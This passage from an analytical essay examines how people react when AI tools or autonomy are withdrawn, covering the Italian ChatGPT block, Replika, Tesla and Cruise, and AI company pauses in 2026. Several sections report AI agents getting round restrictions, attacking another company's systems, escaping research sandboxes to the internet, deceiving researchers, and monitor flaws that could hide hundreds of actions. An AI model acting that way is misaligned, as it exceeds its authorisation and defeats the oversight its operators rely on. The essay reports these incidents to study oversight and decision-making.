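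Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points among Italians who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. They reported this as a fall in output of around 50%, since the sample average was 2.4%. They found no significant difference over the next three working days.

Italians looked for ways to get around the block. The share of Google searches about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT and then carried on as before.

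The 50% figure is fragile, however. The other three measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure among programmers without a listed organisation. The group whose releases fell included about 960 Italians, so the effect amounts to roughly 23 fewer releases over two days.

It also disappears from the latest version of the paper. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces the earlier analysis with one of more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. This time, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at whether a programmer produced anything on a given day and found no significant overall change. Programmers with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, after which the effect shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners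 faulty code that they struggled to correct. Italians did resolve fewer reported problems, but that result is only marginally significant after correcting for the number of tests.

If that is right, there was hardly any early fall to recover from. But both versions cover only the first days of the block. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over all four weeks. They counted new projects, code updates and proposed changes, and found that Italian output was 6.4% lower during the block and returned to its earlier level after the block ended.

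The weekly estimates don't show a steady recovery. Compared with the last week before the block, output was down by 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. If people had recovered by adapting or by using a VPN, output should not have fallen again in the fourth week. The estimates are imprecise enough that output may have been about 6% lower throughout.

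The two teams also disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and did not change significantly among the rest. They say these novices had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, although the estimate for that period doesn't differ significantly from the level before the block. The teams defined beginners differently and covered different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement.

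### Adaptation or evasion

Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out evasion by looking only at the first week, assuming few people would have had a VPN by then. The effect was about the same size. But in Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so the first week is a poor test of the effect without evasion.

Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs on their machines. If VPN use explained the recovery in their 2023 paper, programmers affiliated with an organisation should have recovered slowly, yet they were back to normal by the Wednesday. That result depends on only 23 releases, too few to count in favour of adaptation. OpenAI could have settled the matter by counting how many Italian accounts kept logging in from apparently foreign addresses.

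Even a complete recovery in output would be weak evidence of hedonic adaptation, because neither team asked the programmers how they felt. They could write as much code as before and still resent working without ChatGPT. Output is a better measure of switching costs, which look small here for most people, perhaps because few programmers had reorganised their work around ChatGPT by early 2023.

The coding firm's engineers could evade a withdrawal without a VPN. If the firm required them to approve each merge again, they could approve everything without reading it, and the agent would keep its autonomy in practice. A manager who heard no complaints after a month might conclude that her staff had adapted, when they were just approving merges they hadn't read. She could check by timing the approvals.

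### Replika's change of character

Replika is an AI companion app, and about half of its users treat their companion as a romantic partner. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened after 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere, so companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject".

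Many users wrote on Reddit and Discord that they were in crisis or heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues compared posts from before and after the change and found reactions typical of losing a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. In separate surveys, active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. (That expectation is a forecast, so it may be too gloomy. The reactions on Reddit were not forecasts.)

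According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), later work by De Freitas and colleagues examined the Replika case together with the launch of GPT-5. Across 54,861 posts, negative language, talk of loss and wishes for the old version's return increased after the updates. It proposes that users react this way when a change affects traits they regard as central to who the companion is, which would make their reaction a matter of attachment.

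It is harder to say whether users got over the loss. Luka may have adjusted its filters several times after the first update, and De Freitas and colleagues report that the first update seems to have had the largest impact. Adaptation would produce that pattern, but so would the most upset users leaving and no longer posting.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let users who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companions, including erotic role play, but did not give newer users that option. An endowment account explains the distinction well. Suppose the feature is worth 10 units to anyone who has never had it, losses weigh twice as much as equal gains (λ = 2), and offering it to one more user exposes the company to 15 units of legal risk. The company would then restore the feature for existing users, who feel a loss of 20 without it, but withhold it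 from newcomers, who only forgo a gain of 10.

Payment explains it equally well. Erotic role play was a subscription feature, so everyone who lost it had paid for it, up to $299.99 for lifetime access. A company has reason to give paying customers what they bought even if none of them is loss averse. To separate the two explanations, Luka would have had to offer some existing users a full refund instead. If they had refused it and demanded much more than they had paid, the endowment effect or attachment would be the more likely explanation.

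### Withdrawals under other conditions

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people excessively. Users mocked the new version, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later said that users in small trials had seemed to like the update, so it may have had some appeal. But hardly anyone had had time to get used to it, and the previous version was available to replace it.

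Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, took longer to withdraw access. It announced in October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. Tapering should soften the final loss, but four weeks gives users little time to adapt. If the limit halved a teenager's benefit from 10 to 5, and their reference point closed 30% of the gap each month, the reference point would fall only to 8.5 before the chats ended.

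The Chinese cases involve many more people. In April 2026, the government issued rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, to take effect on 15 July. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that providers must warn against excessive use and step in when someone seems addicted, and that the rules ban content that encourages dependency at the expense of real relationships. The rules as described don't forbid custom agents outright, but three large companies stopped offering them. Tencent's Yuanbao did so in June, Alibaba's Qwen set 10 July as the end date for its humanlike agents, and ByteDance's Doubao, a chatbot with over 300 million monthly users, chose 15 July.

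How the companies handled users' data seems to have mattered. Tencent's users protested over lost chat histories, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Doubao gave its users until 15 October to view and export their conversations, and The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that Doubao's notice directed them to a separate companion app. Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026) describes a mixed reaction on the social network Weibo, where some users objected, citing long-term companionship, and others called the shutdown a sensible business decision. Ma and Zhang's newspaper is state-run and may have played down the anger.

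| Case | Length of use | Notice | Replacement | Who decided | Whether access returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Up to four months | None | None from OpenAI | A regulator | Yes, after four weeks |
| Replika's erotic role play, 2023 | Months or years | None | The same companion without it | The company, after a regulator's order | Yes, after seven weeks, for existing users |
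| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Days | None | The previous version | The company, after complaints | No |
| Character.AI chat for minors, 2025 | Up to three years | Four weeks | Tools for making stories and videos | The company, facing lawsuits | None reported |
| Doubao's custom agents, 2026 | Months or years | About ten days | A separate companion app | The company, as new rules took effect | None reported |

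The five cases in this table differ in so many ways that several rules would fit them equally well. One is that notice and a replacement make a withdrawal last, since the two cases in which access returned had neither. But Character.AI and Doubao also faced lawsuits or new rules, which would have made it risky to give in however their users felt. Long use and companionship also occur together, so we can't tell whether Replika's users suffered because they had adapted or because they were in love.

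The cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Character.AI took away something people had used for years and did not restore it within weeks. Programmers in Italy lost a popular AI tool when it was blocked there, and their output did not collapse. But neither these cases nor GPT-4o's retirement involved an AI system's permission to act unsupervised.

The Chinese shutdowns would allow a better test, because the companies acted on different dates. In late June, Yuanbao's users had already lost their agents while Doubao's still had theirs, so researchers could have compared the two groups, allowing for differences between the apps. The complaints about Doubao that Ma and Zhang reported on 5 July came from people who had not yet lost anything and were predicting how they would feel. Asking them again in January would show how many were right.

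## When autonomy was withdrawn for safety

When a recall stops a car from doing something on its own, the owner still has the same car and can still drive it. Such recalls are therefore more like the coding firm's decision than retiring a chatbot is. AI companies began making similar decisions about their own agents in 2026.

### Two Tesla recalls

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta could steer, brake and turn on city streets while the driver supervised. From October 2020, it had a setting that let the car roll through some junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles an hour, but only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, discussed the feature with Tesla at two meetings in January 2022. The day after the second, Tesla agreed to disable the feature in all 53,822 cars that had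 the software, which it did through a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

Drivers lost a few seconds at each junction, and no protest like the one over GPT-4o followed. Every driver knows how to stop, so switching costs can't have mattered and any barrier would have been psychological. But the stakes were tiny, and Zeif and Yechiam found little or no loss aversion at small stakes. The drivers also had no say in the decision. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted there had been no safety issue, but Tesla had little prospect of keeping the feature because rolling through a stop sign is illegal and NHTSA could have ordered a recall.

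Removing the setting did not fully remove the behaviour. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same software, and the faults NHTSA listed included failing to stop completely at stop signs before entering a junction. In October 2025, some drivers reported that a faster mode called Mad Max was rolling through stop signs. If they were right, the cars had regained this freedom without any public decision to grant it.

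In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, to change how Autopilot monitored drivers' attention. Autopilot's Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane, but the driver must stay attentive. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had been investigating since August 2021, after several crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and it later counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot seemed to play a part. Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis but sent out an update that made the warnings more prominent, checked drivers' attention more strictly and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed the checks.

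Owners kept Autosteer but lost some freedom to look away, which a few had enjoyed for eight years. Loss aversion would favour a compromise like this, since tighter supervision takes less from people than removing the feature. But NHTSA could also have accepted the compromise on safety grounds alone, if it thought Autosteer was safe enough when drivers paid attention.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update were still crashing, and part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had let owners, the people who would miss the convenience most, decide whether to accept that part of the withdrawal. The share who refused or reversed it would roughly indicate how reluctant owners were, although frequent false alarms could lead even a driver with no loss aversion to do the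 same.

### Cruise's driverless permits

In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless taxi rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Within days, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet. In October, a Cruise car hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver, effective immediately, and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

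The department withdrew the cars' autonomy but left in place Cruise's permit to test them with a safety driver. The coding firm would do much the same if it restored review and kept the agent.

Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless rides in other states too. It then recalled the software in 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024, it put cars back on the road in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people behind the wheel, but it never regained its driverless permits in California. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

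Riders had little reason to resist the suspension, because they had been able to pay for rides across the city for less than eleven weeks and could still take a Waymo or an ordinary taxi. The department's officials lost nothing by suspending Cruise. Under the earlier model, a regulator that never shared the benefit should act at a lower level of danger than users who have come to rely on it.

General Motors' decision in 2024 is weak evidence about loss aversion. The company had a great deal to lose, but by then Cruise had been without its California permits for over a year, and Waymo was well ahead.

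### OpenAI's pauses

When an AI company restricts its own agents, its staff both make the decision and lose the convenience. That makes OpenAI's pauses in 2026 the closest known match to the coding firm.

The first such withdrawal OpenAI has described involved a model built to work unattended for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When staff began using it, it sometimes got round restrictions to finish a task, so OpenAI paused access.

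OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs. It also built a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before publishing its account.

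The model returned to use with less freedom than before. If the monitor detects a possible problem, it can pause the work and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been tuning the system to interrupt less often. That could mean that OpenAI is correcting false alarms, or that staff who miss uninterrupted work are gradually getting it back. We can't tell which because OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitor interrupts, how often users let the model continue, or how often they are right to do so.

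A larger pause followed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

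OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the burden is permanent, because monitoring adds roughly 20%, by OpenAI's estimate, to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. On fixed hardware, that would leave about 17% less computing power for the work itself (1 − 1/1.2).

OpenAI's managers also had to worry about rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios adds that this difference could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing for expected stock market listings. Anthropic may have been right about its models, but its statement is still a rare public record of a company considering a pause and deciding it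 didn't need one.

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. The failed shutdown caused this delay, not reluctance to stop the model. Automated revocation can remove the temptation to keep a useful agent running only if the mechanism works.

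During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet, according to the company, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. Its models no longer had internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

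Three weeks later, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's conduct is hard to reconcile with any claim that firms can't bring themselves to stop using an agent they rely on. It is weaker evidence against a gap between the thresholds for granting and withdrawing autonomy. When a company pauses its agents after they have attacked another company, we learn only that the danger had passed its threshold for withdrawing autonomy, which could still be well above its threshold for granting it.

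OpenAI also paused its own research but kept selling to customers. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during the pause, in the week before 29 September. The released models may have been safer than the research models, or OpenAI may simply have wanted to protect its revenue.

### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the evening of 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards.

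Anthropic apologised to customers and objected to the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that applying such a standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. It therefore thought the danger was no greater than one companies and governments already tolerated. Anthropic also stood to lose customers and revenue, so loss aversion isn't needed to explain its objection.

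The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days, although the restoration came closer to 18 days after the evening of the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

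Fable 5 was slightly different when customers regained access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the requests that the filter blocks. Subscribers on several plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. McCann warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

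The first public reactions were more about how sudden the order was than about work that people could no longer do. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* opened with "it was nice while it lasted", and Willison (2026), a software developer, called the news "nuts". A journalist and a developer can't represent all of Anthropic's customers, though, and surprise at a government order is closer to reactance than to missing a tool.

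The two accounts of the reference point predict very different losses here. Under the updating rule, at 30% a month, three days of use would have moved a customer's reference point only about 0.35 units towards a benefit worth 10, so losing Fable 5 would hardly have hurt. On Kőszegi and Rabin's account, a customer who had confidently expected to keep the model would have felt nearly the full loss of 10. Anthropic could have tested these predictions by asking customers on the day after the suspension what compensation they would consider fair, and asking a comparable group the same question about losing a model they had used for a year. Both groups would have needed an equally good model to fall back on.

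The suspension also did not change the agents' permissions. A customer who let Claude Code work without approving each step could still do so with Opus 4.8. The Fable 5 case is therefore useful evidence about losing access to a model for safety reasons, but not about returning to supervision.

### The release that never happened

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar describes it as an expected improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, the model had deceived researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

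If losses weigh more than forgone gains, customers should accept a cancelled release more easily than the withdrawal of a model they already use. The two cases seem at first to fit this prediction. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 on its own initiative, while Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only under orders and protested publicly. The length of the wait doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so its customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, while Anthropic's customers were without Fable 5 for less than three weeks.

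But an unreleased model has no customers and brings in no revenue, and nobody has built a product on it. Even a company that gave gains and losses equal weight would lose less by holding back such a model than by recalling one in use. OpenAI also thought its own model fell short on safety, whereas Anthropic thought Fable 5 was safe enough.

Most customers probably had no firm expectation of getting GPT-6.1 either. On Kőszegi and Rabin's account, cancelling it would have felt more like a loss if OpenAI had announced a launch date and taken orders. Some people were impatient even without a firm date. TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*, a Chinese technology news article, says in passing that countless people had been pressing for the new version, which arrived 75 days after the previous Astra. "Countless" is a figure of speech, so it doesn't show how strongly customers felt.

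In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks at lower cost, so the model may have been worth the wait. Customers who had never used GPT-6.1 had nothing to compare it with, whereas those who regained Fable 5 could notice every harmless request that the new filter blocked.

A staged launch would make a fairer comparison. Suppose a company gives a new agent to a random tenth of its subscribers, then finds a fault a month later and withdraws it for everyone. Only the first group loses an agent they had been using, but all subscribers pay the same price and get the same warning. If 3% of the first group and 1% of the rest cancelled in the following month, neither the price nor the danger could explain the difference. To rule out the burden of redoing work as another explanation, the company would have to compensate the first group for it. Companies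 often launch products in stages, so some may already have the data.

### What the cases have in common

The table leaves out GPT-6.1, because nobody outside OpenAI had it to lose.

| Case | Visible harm beforehand | Length | What came back | Who bore most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops, 2022 | None reported | No official end | Nothing officially | Drivers, though very little |
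| Tesla's Autopilot, 2023 | Fatal crashes | No official end | Autosteer stayed, with stricter checks | Drivers |
| Cruise, 2023 | A serious injury | Permanent in California | Testing with human drivers | The company |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | Unauthorised actions, but no injury or major damage reported | Not published | Limited access with a monitor | The company |
| OpenAI's research, July and August 2026 | An attack on another company | Two weeks for some training, longer for other work | Work under tighter isolation and monitoring | The company |
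| OpenAI's research, September 2026 | A contained breach | 11 days | Training without internet access | The company |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | None reported | About 18 days | The model, with a stricter filter | Customers and the company |

Serious harm preceded the withdrawal in three of the seven cases. In two others, rolling stops and Fable 5, a government prompted the withdrawal. OpenAI acted on its own after the contained breach in September, but its agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, which probably made its managers quicker to act. No company in these cases withdrew autonomy in response to a written risk estimate, such as the coding firm's 3%, before anything had gone wrong.

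People mostly restored a restricted version, and full autonomy did not officially return in any of these cases. If missing the convenience were the strongest influence, we might expect them to have restored the old arrangement as soon as the pressure eased. But a restricted version can give users most of what they value. Someone who wants an agent to work overnight may not care whether it can reach the internet, and OpenAI's researchers may have missed the lost access very little once their training runs were going again.

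OpenAI mostly bore the loss itself when it decided to pause. Tesla's drivers and Anthropic's customers lost something after a government stepped in. Cruise came closest to taking a useful freedom away from paying customers on its own initiative when it stopped its rides outside California, but a regulator had suspended it two days earlier. None of these cases shows a company taking a popular kind of autonomy away from its customers because of a risk when it expected no government order. Loss aversion would help explain why such a case is missing, as would fear of losing revenue.

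### Withdrawals that nobody recorded

Managers who discuss a warning and decide to carry on seldom announce it. The public cases therefore mostly omit the decisions the argument is about, and could make firms look much more willing to withdraw autonomy than they are.

A small calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Let s be the share of warnings that lead to a withdrawal, c the chance that a withdrawal becomes public, and d the chance that a decision to carry on becomes public. Then

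share of public cases that are withdrawals = sc / [sc + (1 − s)d]

Suppose firms withdraw autonomy after 20 of every 100 warnings, and the public hears about 75% of the withdrawals but only 5% of the decisions to carry on. The public would hear of 15 withdrawals and 4 decisions to carry on, and conclude that firms withdraw autonomy after 79% of warnings instead of 20%.

The bias could also go in the opposite direction for ordinary firms. They rarely announce that an administrator has turned off an agent's auto mode. Many small withdrawals may have gone smoothly and left as little trace as decisions to continue.

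Even the incidents behind the decisions can stay hidden. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. If OpenAI had known before July and kept its agents running unchanged, it tolerated a known danger. But "weeks" before September could also mean August, after the first pause had begun, so the case may not show this.

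In a letter to OpenAI of 9 September, the US senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal asked the company to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *The Straits Times*. One incident can affect many organisations, so OpenAI may have had far fewer than 100 chances to pause.

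To show how managers responded to warnings, a company would need to keep a log of its decisions and write each entry before anyone knew the outcome. A full list of incidents would show only how many warnings there were. When the company grants autonomy, it would record the benefit it expects, the risk it believes it is taking and the highest risk it would accept. For every later warning, it would record its new estimates and its decision, even if it decided to do nothing. It would also record who decided, whether they used the agent themselves and what the company would have lost by going back. Applications that the company turned down belong in the log too, because they show its threshold for granting autonomy.

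Road safety offers a partial model. US carmakers have to give NHTSA a chronology of the events that led to a recall, and NHTSA publishes investigations that it closes without a recall. Researchers can therefore count some of the warnings that didn't lead to one, but not the ones a carmaker dealt with privately. AI companies may be unwilling to publish such records while a security flaw is still open. Blumenthal wants the law to require independent auditors, who could read the full log and publish the totals after a delay.

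With enough entries, researchers could compare the risks at which firms refused to grant autonomy with the risks at which they left it in place, among firms with similar agents and similar difficulty going back. The coding firm would record its 2% limit in January and, a year later, report that the risk was 3% and the agent was still merging code.
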